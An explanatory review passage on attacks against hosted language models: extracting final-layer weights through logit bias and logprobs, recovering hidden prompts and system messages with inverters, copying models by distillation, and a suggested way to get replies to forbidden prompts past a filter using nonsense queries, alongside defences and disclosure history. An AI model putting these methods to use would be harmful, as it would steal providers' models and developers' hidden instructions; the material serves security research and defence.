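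This was the first time anyone had extracted precise weights from a commercial language model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer, though its width gives a rough idea of the model's total size and its weights might help with other attacks. The researchers doubted that the method could reach a second layer, because a single non-linear step invalidates the rank argument.

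### A second estimate and what it can detect

Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The API sometimes returned slightly different logprobs for the same prompt, perhaps because OpenAI ran copies of the model on different hardware. To avoid mixing outputs from different copies, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query and used the gap between their logprobs to identify the copy. They estimated that this precaution would raise the cost of recovering the final layer from $512 to $2,724.

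The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the true h was 4,096. Designers often choose powers of two, and errors in the data can only add directions, so about 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference. The guess is uncertain because OpenAI's babbage-002 has h = 1,536, which isn't a power of two, and a value such as 4,608 (9 × 512) would fit the measurement without any corrupted outputs. Carlini and colleagues withheld their figures, so outsiders can't settle the question by comparing the two studies.

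Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, since most known models with h = 4,096 are about that size. The total could be much higher if the model used a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token.

The relations between logits can also show whether a provider has changed a model. In the toy model, A's logit is always halfway between C's and D's. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't affect this, so it holds for logprobs too: −2.42 is halfway between −0.42 and −4.42. If the provider changes the hidden instructions before the user's prompt, the logprobs change but A stays halfway between C and D. If the provider retrains the final layer, A will almost certainly move. A customer who regularly checks both the logprobs for a fixed prompt and the relations between them could interpret the results as follows:

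| Logprobs | Relations between tokens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Changed | Same | New hidden instructions, or retraining that left W alone |
| Changed | Changed in a few directions only | Retraining with LoRA, a cheap method that makes restricted changes to W |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full retraining |

Finlayson and colleagues tested the principle on Pythia-70M, whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. An output from one copy fitted that copy's relations but not those of the copies saved just before and after it. The researchers left an efficient test for LoRA to later work. Checking outputs against a model's relations could also expose a company that sells an open model under its own name in breach of the licence, but the company could avoid detection by retraining the model slightly.

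### Signatures that are harder to forge

These relations differ from model to model, so they act as a signature on every full output. But anyone who has run the extraction attack can forge that signature by making up logits that satisfy the relations. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a stricter test based on the normalisation step before the final layer.

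Suppose the toy model scaled every hidden state to length √5. The states (1, 2) and (2, 1) already have that length, and in both outputs the squares of A's and B's logits add up to 5. The output (3, 3, 6, 0) satisfies all the linear relations, but 3² + 3² is 18, so this version of the model could not produce it. In a real model, normalisation puts the hidden states on a high-dimensional sphere, and W stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse that contains every genuine output. In tests with four open models, outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced them than to any other model's ellipse.

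Every known method of forging this signature requires finding the ellipse, whose equation has h(h + 3)/2 unknown coefficients. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the necessary outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo (assuming its h is 4,650), and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Solving for the coefficients takes time proportional to h⁶, so doubling h multiplies the time by 64. The method worked on a model with a million parameters and h = 64, but by a rough extrapolation it would take thousands of years on a typical 70-billion-parameter model. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that a faster method may exist. Finding the ellipse would also reveal more about W, because it would narrow the unknown matrix G to a rotation or reflection.

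A signature can remain even when the API hides the logprobs and shows only the order of the tokens. In the toy model, A always ranks between C and D, so only 8 of the 24 possible orders can occur, and an output that ranks A first must come from another model. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) tested this on Pythia-70M in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*. After one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of the complete rankings they had collected before the step. They also proved that finding a matrix that fits a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, though typical cases might be easier.

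Rankings also leak information about the final layer, because tokens whose logits rise and fall together tend to move up and down the ranking together. SVD on many complete rankings therefore reveals the hidden dimension h and an approximation of the final-layer matrix W. On Pythia-70M, the recovered matrix was too inaccurate to forge the signature. When the API showed only the top k tokens, k had to reach about 16,000, out of a vocabulary of 50,304, before the recovered matrix was closer to W than a sister model's final layer was. A provider could therefore show several hundred ranked tokens, enough to identify the model, without revealing much of W.

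### Recovering hidden prompts

Logprobs can also reveal a hidden prompt. *Language Model Inversion* (2023), by John Morris and colleagues, trained a second model, called an inverter, to reconstruct the prompt from the probabilities of every possible next token. The inverter used only the probabilities for the first token of the reply, partly because full outputs are expensive to obtain through an API.

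*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used the rank argument to reduce the number of logprobs needed. Since the full output depends on only h numbers, about h logprobs contain all the information in it. In the toy model, subtracting C's logprob from A's and B's gives (−2, −1), which is the hidden state (1, 2) with its numbers swapped and their signs reversed. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the method would need about 4,600 logprobs per step instead of 100,277.

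The saving lets the inverter read many steps of the reply, which helps because some parts of a prompt affect only later output. Nazir and colleagues trained inverters on open Llama models' replies to 2 million prompts. The table shows how often the inverter recovered a prompt word for word. The first row uses prompts like those in training, and the other two use kinds of prompts the inverter hadn't trained on.

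| Prompts | Llama 2 Chat, best earlier method | Llama 2 Chat, new method | Llama 3 Instruct, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 23.4% | 51.1% | 32.6% |
| Programming tasks | 16.9% | 60.5% | 21.6% |
| Conversations | 6.6% | 13.0% | 5.1% |

The inverter for Llama 2 Chat used 64 steps and the one for Llama 3 Instruct used 32, which may account for part of the gap between their results. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training makes its prompts harder to recover. They also report success in recovering system messages, which hold developers' hidden instructions.

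These tests used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for which the researchers could compute every logprob. Training an inverter in the same way on an API model with h = 4,096 would take about 131 billion logprobs (2 million prompts × 16 steps × 4,096 tokens). To avoid this, Nazir and colleagues propose adapting an inverter trained on one model to another without further training. An attacker can sometimes get the prompt by asking the model for it. The best such request recovered 61.5% of the programming prompts from Llama 2 before its chat training, while the inverter recovered 48.1%.

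### Defences and their costs

Carlini and colleagues suggest several defences, most of which make the API less useful or the model more expensive to run:

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Prevents it | Developers lose a way to steer the model's word choice |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Prevents recovery of exact logits | Developers can block words but not favour them |
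| Refuse requests that use both logit bias and logprobs | Makes it about ten times as expensive | Developers can't combine the two settings |
| Add noise to the logits | Makes the recovered W less accurate | The logprobs become less accurate for everyone |
| Limit biased queries per prompt | Stops the attacker from collecting h logits for one prompt | The provider has to track queries across all its users, which raises privacy concerns |
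| Add false directions to W | Makes h look larger than it is | The outputs become slightly noisy |
| Add a non-linear step and another large layer at the end | Breaks the rank argument | The last matrix alone has over 10 billion weights if V is 100,000 |

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* discusses detecting suspicious queries as a defence, but attackers have often got past such systems in other settings. It also describes adding false directions to the final layer, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768.

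Callers who can ban tokens can learn more than Carlini and colleagues assumed. According to the 2026 study of rankings, a caller can ban the most likely token, see which one replaces it, ban that one too, and continue until the complete ranking is known. Keeping the list of banned tokens short prevents this. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI allowed logit bias on at most 300 tokens per request. With the same limit on banned tokens, a caller could rank only about the top 301, far fewer than the 16,000 or so needed to learn much about Pythia-70M's final layer.

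Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack in December 2023. Google and OpenAI responded by restricting the combination of logit bias and logprobs. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. From then on, logit bias no longer affected the top logprobs that OpenAI returned. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so the attack had never worked on its models.

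The restriction made an attack more expensive but still possible. For a model with h = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering the final layer would cost $512 with logprobs and $16,384 with the simplest method that doesn't use them. At the same price per call, the best method in the table of variants above would cost about $7,600. The attacker pays this only once and can publish the recovered layer, which lets anyone obtain full outputs from that model much more cheaply.

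Since then, providers have moved away from returning logprobs, at least for their newest models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major provider that still provided them, and only for a few models. However, Google also offered them that year, according to its guide.

The attack depends more on logit bias than on logprobs, which some versions don't need. OpenAI's documentation still lists logit bias in 2026, though support varies by model, particularly among reasoning models. A reasoning model that accepted logit bias would probably still be harder to attack. The methods that don't use logprobs compare answers to the same prompt under different biases, so they need the same hidden state each time. If a reasoning model's intermediate steps differ between requests, the hidden state that produces the answer differs too.

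## What can be proved about recovering the rest of the model

The attack on production models recovers the final layer W only up to an unknown matrix G. No better attack could remove G completely, because the outputs of a transformer with residual connections do not determine its exact W, even with full logits for every prompt. Carlini and colleagues proved this by changing the model's weights without changing any of its outputs.

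### Rotating the hidden states

Suppose someone rotates every hidden state in the toy model by a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x) and (1, 2) becomes (−2, 1). Rotating the rows of W in the same way gives the original logits again:

| Token | Row of W | Rotated row | Row of W times (1, 2) | Rotated row times (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
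| C | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| D | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |

The earlier layers must also change for the hidden state to come out rotated. Because residual connections add each layer's output to the hidden state, the input embedding table and every layer's output matrix must produce rotated vectors, and every layer's input matrix must undo the rotation. If S is the rotation and an input matrix M originally multiplied the hidden state x, the new matrix M·S⁻¹ multiplies S·x, which still gives M·x. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, calls this a coupled rotation of all the matrices that touch the hidden state.

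In a model without normalisation, S can be any invertible matrix, not just a rotation. For example, S can double the first number of each hidden state, as long as the next matrix halves it again.

Normalisation rules out this kind of stretching. Suppose each layer first divides the hidden state by its length, so the state (1, 2) becomes (0.45, 0.89). Doubling the first number beforehand gives (2, 2), which normalises to (0.71, 0.71). Halving the first number to undo this gives (0.35, 0.71), which is 0.79 times the correct result. For the state (2, 1), the same steps give 0.54 times the correct result. Because the factor differs between hidden states, no fixed change to the weights can correct it. Rotations and reflections, whose matrices are called orthogonal, avoid the problem because they preserve length.

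Real normalisation layers have some extra parts, and Carlini and colleagues extended the proof to cover them:

- **Gains.** RMSNorm usually multiplies each of the h numbers by its own learned factor after scaling. A rotation mixes the numbers, so the next matrix has to correct for the factors as well. If Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains and U the rotation, replacing M with M·Γ·Uᵀ·Γ⁻¹ restores the original result.
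- **Centring.** LayerNorm subtracts the average first, so the proof uses only rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place or reverse it.
- **The small constant.** Most models add a tiny number to the length to avoid dividing by zero. This makes no difference, because the length is the same before and after a rotation.

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) appears to contradict this by finding that usually only reorderings and sign changes of the h numbers are possible. But that result requires the gains to stay separate from the neighbouring matrices, and the paper notes that its theorem doesn't describe what someone could identify from inputs and outputs.

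For LLaMA 65B, with h = 8,192, the matrix G has about 67 million unknown entries. Finding the ellipse that contains the model's outputs would narrow G to an orthogonal matrix, which by Carlini and colleagues' count has about half as many free numbers. These 34 million numbers amount to 13% of the final layer but only 0.05% of the whole model. The count doesn't grow with the number of layers, because all layers share the same rotation.

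Some changes to a layer's weights also leave the model's function unchanged. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector from the hidden states and uses only their dot product, so doubling every query vector and halving every key vector does not affect the output. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), the same holds for any invertible matrix applied to the queries and undone in the keys, and for reordering the heads. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes a way to make the hidden state wider without changing the model's function, so even the model's width is uncertain.

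### Why an equivalent model is enough

The impossibility proof doesn't protect the model's owner, because someone who recovered any equivalent model could run it, sell access to it or train it further. The copy's logits would have the same signature as the original's.

The unknown rotation matters more to an attacker who assembles a model from separately recovered parts. If they got the final layer through the API and a middle layer another way, one might be rotated relative to the other. They would have to find that rotation before using the two layers together.

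The exact methods for finding an equivalent model so far work only on isolated parts of it. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) attacks the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Its attack works with GELU and SiLU, two smooth activations that earlier attacks on ReLU networks couldn't handle. It uses the curvature of the block's output to find the directions of the hidden weights, then keeps those directions fixed and fits the remaining parameters with further queries. However, the attacker must feed numbers directly into the block and read its numerical output, which a text API doesn't allow.

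### Logit rank

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies how a model's predictions depend on the text, without using the model's weights. It divides a text into a history, such as a prompt, and a future, a possible continuation. It then defines a table with one row for each history and one column for each pair of a future and a next token. Each entry is the logit of that next token after the history and the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. A model has logit rank d if no such table, however large, has more than d linearly independent rows.

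Take a model with only two tokens, A and B. Its centred logit for A is the number of As so far minus the number of Bs, and its logit for B is the same number with the opposite sign. The table shows A's logit after three histories and three futures:

| History | No future | Future "A" | Future "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| AAA | 3 | 4 | 2 |

In every column, the third row is twice the first minus the second. The row for any other history is also a combination of the first two, so the model has logit rank 2. Someone can work out how the model would continue AAA by querying only texts that start with A or B.

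The rank argument for the final layer covers only the next token, which corresponds to the column with no future. It doesn't imply that the larger table has low rank, so Golowich and colleagues tested whether it does. They built tables with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures for open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using the 50 most likely tokens for each future. The singular values fell steadily. For the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7b, the i-th value was roughly proportional to 1/i^0.536.

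If the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank is enough to approximate a table to any given accuracy, however large the table grows, whereas below 0.5 the necessary rank grows in proportion to the table. Most of the trained models had exponents slightly above 0.5, while a version of OLMo-1b saved before training had an exponent of 0.374, so the low rank seems to come from training rather than the architecture. Nobody can compute the full table, because its size grows exponentially with the length of the text, but the exponent stayed about the same as the tested tables grew.

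### Generating text from unrelated prompts

Golowich and colleagues used this structure to continue a prompt without giving the prompt to the model during generation. They first expressed the target prompt's row as a weighted combination of other prompts' rows. To generate each token, they appended the text generated so far to each of the other prompts, queried the model, combined the logits with the same weights, and sampled the next token from the result.

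They tested this on OLMo-1b with 50 target prompts from Wikipedia, generating five 15-token continuations for each. In the harder version, the other prompts were nonsense made by shuffling tokens among real texts. The combined predictions were still closer to the model's true predictions than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shortened context. The continuations generally contained clear traces of the target prompt.

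To find the weights, however, Golowich and colleagues had to query the model on the target prompt followed by various futures. They expect that an attacker could instead calculate the weights on another, perhaps weaker, model, because different models show similar relations between prompts. They left this to future work. If it works, someone could get a reply to a forbidden prompt by sending the provider only nonsense, which might get past a prompt filter. The method doesn't copy the model, since every new token requires more queries to it.

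### Learning a copy from queries

A second paper by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), proves that low logit rank also makes a model learnable. An attacker who can choose any text and see the logits of all possible next tokens can build a copy in polynomial time. Success means a small total variation distance between the original's and the copy's probability distributions over whole texts of T tokens. The result still holds if the model has only approximately low logit rank, as long as the average error of the low-rank approximation is small enough.

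An attacker needs to be able to choose the queries. Suppose a model writes 100 random bits followed by a final bit, which usually indicates whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd or even but is sometimes wrong. Golowich and colleagues show that a model with a logit rank of only 2 can produce this pattern, called a noisy parity. An attacker who only collects the model's texts has to find the secret set among 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possibilities, and researchers widely believe that no efficient method exists.

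The problem becomes easy when the attacker can query the model. They submit 100 zeros, look at the logits for the final bit, and then change one position at a time to a one. The logits swap whenever that position is in the secret set, so 101 queries reveal the whole set. Noisy parity is a worst case. It shows that low logit rank alone doesn't guarantee that a model can be copied from samples, though copying an ordinary language model this way may still work.

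The general algorithm has to deal with rows that are far too long to write down. It works roughly as follows:

1. For each position in the text, choose a small set of test futures to stand in for the full row.
2. Collect sample texts from the model. From their beginnings, choose basis histories whose rows can be combined to give the others, as A and B do in the example.
3. Draw new texts and express their beginnings as combinations of the basis histories, using only the test futures.
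4. Check these combinations against the model's logits on other futures. If one fails, add the future that exposed the error to the test set and start again.
5. Once all the checks pass, store the logits of the basis histories. The copy can now generate text without any further queries.

The fourth step must end, because each failure reveals a direction that the test futures had missed, and a model with logit rank d has only d directions. There are therefore roughly d failures per position. Small errors could also grow exponentially as the text gets longer. The algorithm avoids this by calculating the combinations for all positions together and limiting the size of their coefficients.

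The attacker gets a model that copies the original's behaviour but contains none of its layers. Copying the behaviour doesn't require the original's weights, so the unknown rotation doesn't matter.

### How far the theorem is from real models

The theorem assumes a much smaller approximation error than the measurements support. Its guarantee is meaningful only if the average error of the rank-d approximation is below about 1/d^9.5, even before allowing for the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary. Golowich and colleagues measured the error on OLMo2-1b, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens, and found that it fell only as 1/d^0.1.

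| Increase in rank | Measured error falls to | Theorem needs a fall to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 79% | about 3 ten-billionths |
| 100 times | 63% | about 1 part in 10¹⁹ |

At the measured rate, halving the error requires increasing the rank about 1,000-fold. Increasing the rank can't make the theorem apply to the model, because the theorem's requirement tightens far faster than the error falls. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap and ask whether a better algorithm could avoid the dependence on d.

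A polynomial-time algorithm can still need an enormous number of queries. The theorem's bound is proportional to T¹³·d⁴·V⁴/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error in the copy. For texts of 1,000 tokens, a rank of 1,000, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an error of 0.1, this is 10⁷⁵ queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. A calculation within the proof has V instead of V⁴, which would still give 10⁶⁰. These figures are upper limits, and an actual attack might need far fewer queries.

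Golowich and colleagues got a simplified version of the algorithm to work on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable but strange sentences, including one about an upset baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". These samples show that the method can learn some English from a real model, but not how closely the copy matches the original.

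A copy of a low-rank model also isn't necessarily small. A model with an exact logit rank of d is equivalent to one that keeps d numbers as its state and multiplies them by a different d-by-d matrix for each token it reads. With d = 4,000, one of these matrices has 16 million entries, twice as many as TinyStories-8M has parameters. The algorithm stores logits instead of these matrices, but the comparison shows how large a simple linear description can be.

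### When the API returns only text

The theorem assumes that the attacker sees full logits. An attacker who sees only sampled tokens has to estimate the logits by counting how often each token appears, which takes many samples for rare tokens. If every centred logit lies between −λ and λ, Golowich and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows as V·e^(2λ), where V is the vocabulary size. With λ = 10, the exponential factor is about 485 million.

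Some APIs let the caller reduce the number of queries needed by raising the temperature, a setting that divides all the logits by a chosen number before softmax. In the toy model from the first section, a temperature of 4 raises D's probability from 1.2% to 13.4%, so D appears about once in seven draws instead of once in 83. The attacker then multiplies the estimated logits by 4 to undo the change. With a high enough temperature, λ falls to 1 and the exponential part falls to about 7, so the theorem still holds with only a polynomial increase in queries. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could do as well without controlling the temperature.

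### A bound from counting bits

A simple count gives a lower limit on the number of tokens needed to recover a model's exact weights. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.12 trillion bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6, bits. If the weights could be any combination of bits, an attacker who sees only sampled tokens would need at least

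1.12 trillion / 16.6 ≈ 67 billion tokens.

Carlini and colleagues used the same reasoning to calculate how many queries an attacker needs to recover logits without logprobs. Here the limit applies to any method, but it is not especially reassuring for the model's owner, because 67 billion tokens would cost about $670,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million.

A token carries the maximum of 16.6 bits only if the attacker considers all 100,000 possibilities equally likely beforehand, and real tokens carry far less. Suppose the API always returns the most likely token, and the attacker can already narrow it down to two candidates with chances of 90% and 10%. The token then carries 0.47 bits on average, and the number of tokens needed rises to 2.4 trillion. Random sampling reduces the information further, because part of the variation in the answers comes from chance rather than from the weights.

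The lower limit falls to 17 billion tokens if the attacker is satisfied with weights rounded to 4 bits, which need a quarter as many bits. Symmetries also reduce the number of bits to recover, though the shared rotation removes only a tiny fraction. If the company started from an open model, the attacker already knows much of the information in the weights. An API that returns full logits reveals much more per query. With h = 8,192 and 16-bit precision, one output carries roughly 131,000 bits about the hidden state, so about 8.5 million outputs would contain as many bits as the weights. The limit doesn't apply to copying a particular skill, because that doesn't require reproducing all the information in the original's weights.

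Recovery can also be infeasible even when the data contains enough information. The secret set in the noisy parity contains only 100 bits, and with moderate noise a few hundred sample texts would normally be enough to identify it, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it from those samples alone. Recovering a language model's weights from 67 billion tokens could be just as infeasible, even if the tokens determined every weight.

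## Experiments in copying behaviour from outputs

Golowich and colleagues proved that their learning algorithm works under certain assumptions, but so far it has produced only strange children's stories. Distillation has no such guarantee but works much better in practice. It adjusts the weights of a copy, called the student, until its outputs resemble those of the original model, called the teacher. The student usually starts as an existing open model.

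### Two ways to train a copy

An attacker who sees only text trains the student to write the same text. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss. For a prompt x and a teacher's reply of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L_text = −(1/T) · Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. Developers use the same loss to train models on human writing.

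An attacker who also sees probabilities can make the student match all of them at once. If p(v) and q(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v at position t, the loss is

L_prob = (1/T) · Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)).

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Suppose the toy model from the first section is the teacher, and the student assigns each of the four tokens a probability of 25%. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the student's logits up or down. The push on each token's logit is the token's target probability minus the student's probability for it.

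| Token | Teacher's probability | Push if the teacher writes C | Push from the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.9% | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| B | 24.2% | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| C | 65.7% | +0.75 | +0.41 |
| D | 1.2% | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The text loss lowers A, B and D equally, although B is 20 times as likely as D. Over many samples, the pushes from text average to those in the last column, so one set of probabilities can replace many samples at the same position. But a long reply also trains the student at positions that the prompt alone doesn't reach, and for some skills this matters more than having the probabilities.

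### Copying classifiers with nonsense

The earliest copies of language models imitated commercial translation systems and services built on BERT, according to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models. BERT is an open language model that developers adapt to particular tasks, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) adapted BERT to four tasks and then copied each resulting model using mostly nonsensical queries.

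Some queries were random words, and others used text from Wikipedia, with random changes for some tasks. To copy a model that finds answers in a passage, the researchers built each question from random words in the passage, put a word like "what" in front and added a question mark. They then trained a fresh copy of BERT on the replies.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
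|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | failed | 66.8% |

The third row gives F1, a score out of 100 for overlap with the right answer. Returning only the label, without the probabilities, hardly helped the owner, since it lowered the accuracy of copies made using Wikipedia text by at most 0.8 percentage points.

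These copies were better at the task than at reproducing the original's answers. The copy trained on Wikipedia text agreed with the original at an F1 of 86.6 on ordinary questions about a passage, but at only 59.2 on new scrambled questions like those in its training. Krishna and colleagues also trained five originals in the same way from different random starting points, and these agreed with each other at only 53.0 on scrambled questions. Many of a model's answers to nonsense questions evidently depend on chance in its training, and a copy can do the task well without reproducing them.

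The attack was so cheap because the attacker, like the owner, started from BERT, which is free to download. Most of the copy's ability came from BERT, and the attacker needed queries only to adapt it to the task.

### Style and ability in copies of ChatGPT

By 2023 several groups had trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights and up to 150 million tokens of training data from conversations and answers that were already public.

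Crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of them as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the copies did no better than the open models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Starting from a larger model improved the copies, but training on more conversations did not.

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copy also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the untrained model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. In one example, the copy's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same structure and confident tone as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong, which raters without expert knowledge could easily miss.

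Narrow copying went much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modelled on a test called Natural Questions, and trained on those instead:

| Starting model | No ChatGPT data | Public conversations | 6,000 targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted examples closed 5 of the 14 points between the smaller model and ChatGPT, and 7 of the 11 for the larger one. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. Matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks would take either a better starting model or a data set closer in size to the one used for its original training. They acknowledged trying only simple ways of collecting data.

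Two years later, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published its work on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to Nie and colleagues' summary, this work showed that other models can acquire reasoning ability by training on written-out reasoning, without any logits. This contradicts the broad reading of the 2023 result, that imitation copies only style, but not the narrower findings, since a collection of worked solutions is also targeted data. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a student model has to learn facts one at a time but can apply a way of working through a problem to problems it has never seen. Starting models have also improved since LLaMA, and Gudibande and colleagues expected imitation to work between models of similar underlying ability. It is still not known whether anyone can copy a leading model's whole range of knowledge this way.

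### What top-K probabilities leave open

Nie and colleagues compared what an attacker gains from probabilities and from written answers. For probabilities they used U, the measure from the first section of how much top-K access leaves open. For the toy model with K = 2 and only relative scores visible, U is 0.35, because both of these extremes fit what the caller sees:

| Token | A and D as unlikely as possible | A and D as likely as possible | True value |
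|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 17.5% | 8.9% |
| B | 26.9% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| C | 73.1% | 47.5% | 65.7% |
| D | 0% | 17.5% | 1.2% |

A and D together account for 0% in one case and 35% in the other. No other pair that fits is further apart, because the ratio of B to C is always the same.

An attacker who has to commit to one guess can set aside 13.6% for A and D. The KL divergence is then 0.146 whichever extreme is true, and setting aside more or less makes one of the two worse. No method can therefore guarantee an error below 0.146 from this one answer. The same calculation for the Qwen3-0.6B teacher, averaged over 3,200 positions, gives:

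| K | Average U | Error that no method can guarantee to beat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.984 | 0.652 |
| 10 | 0.970 | 0.626 |
| 20 | 0.908 | 0.538 |
| 50 | 0.858 | 0.484 |
| 100 | 0.809 | 0.437 |

These values overstate the protection most real APIs would give, because commercial APIs usually return true logprobs. With true logprobs, the average for K = 20 falls from 0.908 to 0.176.

An attacker who knows which open model the teacher came from can narrow the range further by assuming that later training changed the hidden logits only a little. For K = 20, U falls to 0.492 if no hidden logit rose by more than 1, and to 0.752 if none rose by more than 5. The assumption was wrong in this experiment, where at least one hidden logit rose by more than 5 at 21% of positions. All these figures treat each position separately, but an attacker may be able to combine positions, for example by using the low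 logit rank that Golowich and colleagues measured.

### Passing on a skill in mathematics

The first section gave the main results of Nie and colleagues' experiment in passing mathematical skill from a teacher model to student models. The table below adds students trained on Wikipedia text or on a mixture. Training on 7,473 worked problems from GSM8K, a standard data set, had raised the teacher's score on 500 test problems from 4.0% to 44.6%. The last column shows how much of that gain each student recovered.

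| What the student trained on | Prompts | Score | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no teacher | Wikipedia | 7.4% | 8% |
| Top-K outputs | Wikipedia | 15.3% | 28% |
| Full logits | Wikipedia | 10.2% | 15% |
| Top-K outputs | Mathematics | 8.8% | 12% |
| Full logits | Mathematics | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 worked solutions by the teacher | Mathematics | 43.0% | 96% |
| Worked solutions and logits | Mathematics and Wikipedia | 45.7% | 103% |

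The 12% recovered with top-K outputs is only slightly above the 8% recovered by a student trained without the teacher. The 103% is within the variation between runs, so it doesn't mean the student outperformed the teacher.

Students that closely matched the teacher's probabilities didn't necessarily match its ability. Training on full logits for Wikipedia text removed 97% of the KL divergence that remained after training without the teacher, but the student recovered only 15% of the skill. Top-K training on the same text increased the divergence but recovered 28%. Nie and colleagues suggest that top-K training preserved the teacher's most likely token better while distorting the rest. These results support the distinction between fidelity and accuracy. They also suggest that U, which limits how precisely an attacker can recover probabilities, is a poor guide to how much skill they can copy.

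Part of the gap between logits and worked solutions is because the logits covered only the problem. An attacker with access to logits could also sample a token, add it to the text and query the model again, which would produce the same solutions one token at a time.

The gap also depended on the task. In a second experiment, the teacher was trained to write short programs. Top-K outputs recovered 46% of the gain and full logits recovered 44%, so seeing more of the probabilities made no clear difference. Generated programs again recovered the full gain.

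Part of the mathematics gain may come from formatting. Grading uses the number after a marker that the teacher had learned to write, or the last number in the answer if the marker is missing, so a student can gain points just by learning the expected layout. The teacher was also tiny by current standards, and it shared a base model with its students. When Nie and colleagues used a larger teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, with the 0.6B student, top-K training brought the student's probabilities no closer to the teacher's than training without a teacher did. Training on full logits reduced the divergence only from 0.559 to 0.512. Nie and colleagues didn't measure how much skill passes between models of different sizes or families.

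### Copying a model that grades answers

In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) copied large commercial models into small ones of another family, but only for the task of judging answers. Developers often use a language model as a judge to score other models' answers, compare two answers or rank several. These judgments help developers evaluate and train new models, so a cheap copy of a good judge is valuable.

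The attacker asks the judge only for scores from 1 to 10. If three answers to a question get 8, 5 and 3, the attacker can work out all three pairwise comparisons and the ranking without asking again. This works because the judges were fairly consistent. On average, comparisons derived from their scores matched their direct comparisons 88.7% of the time.

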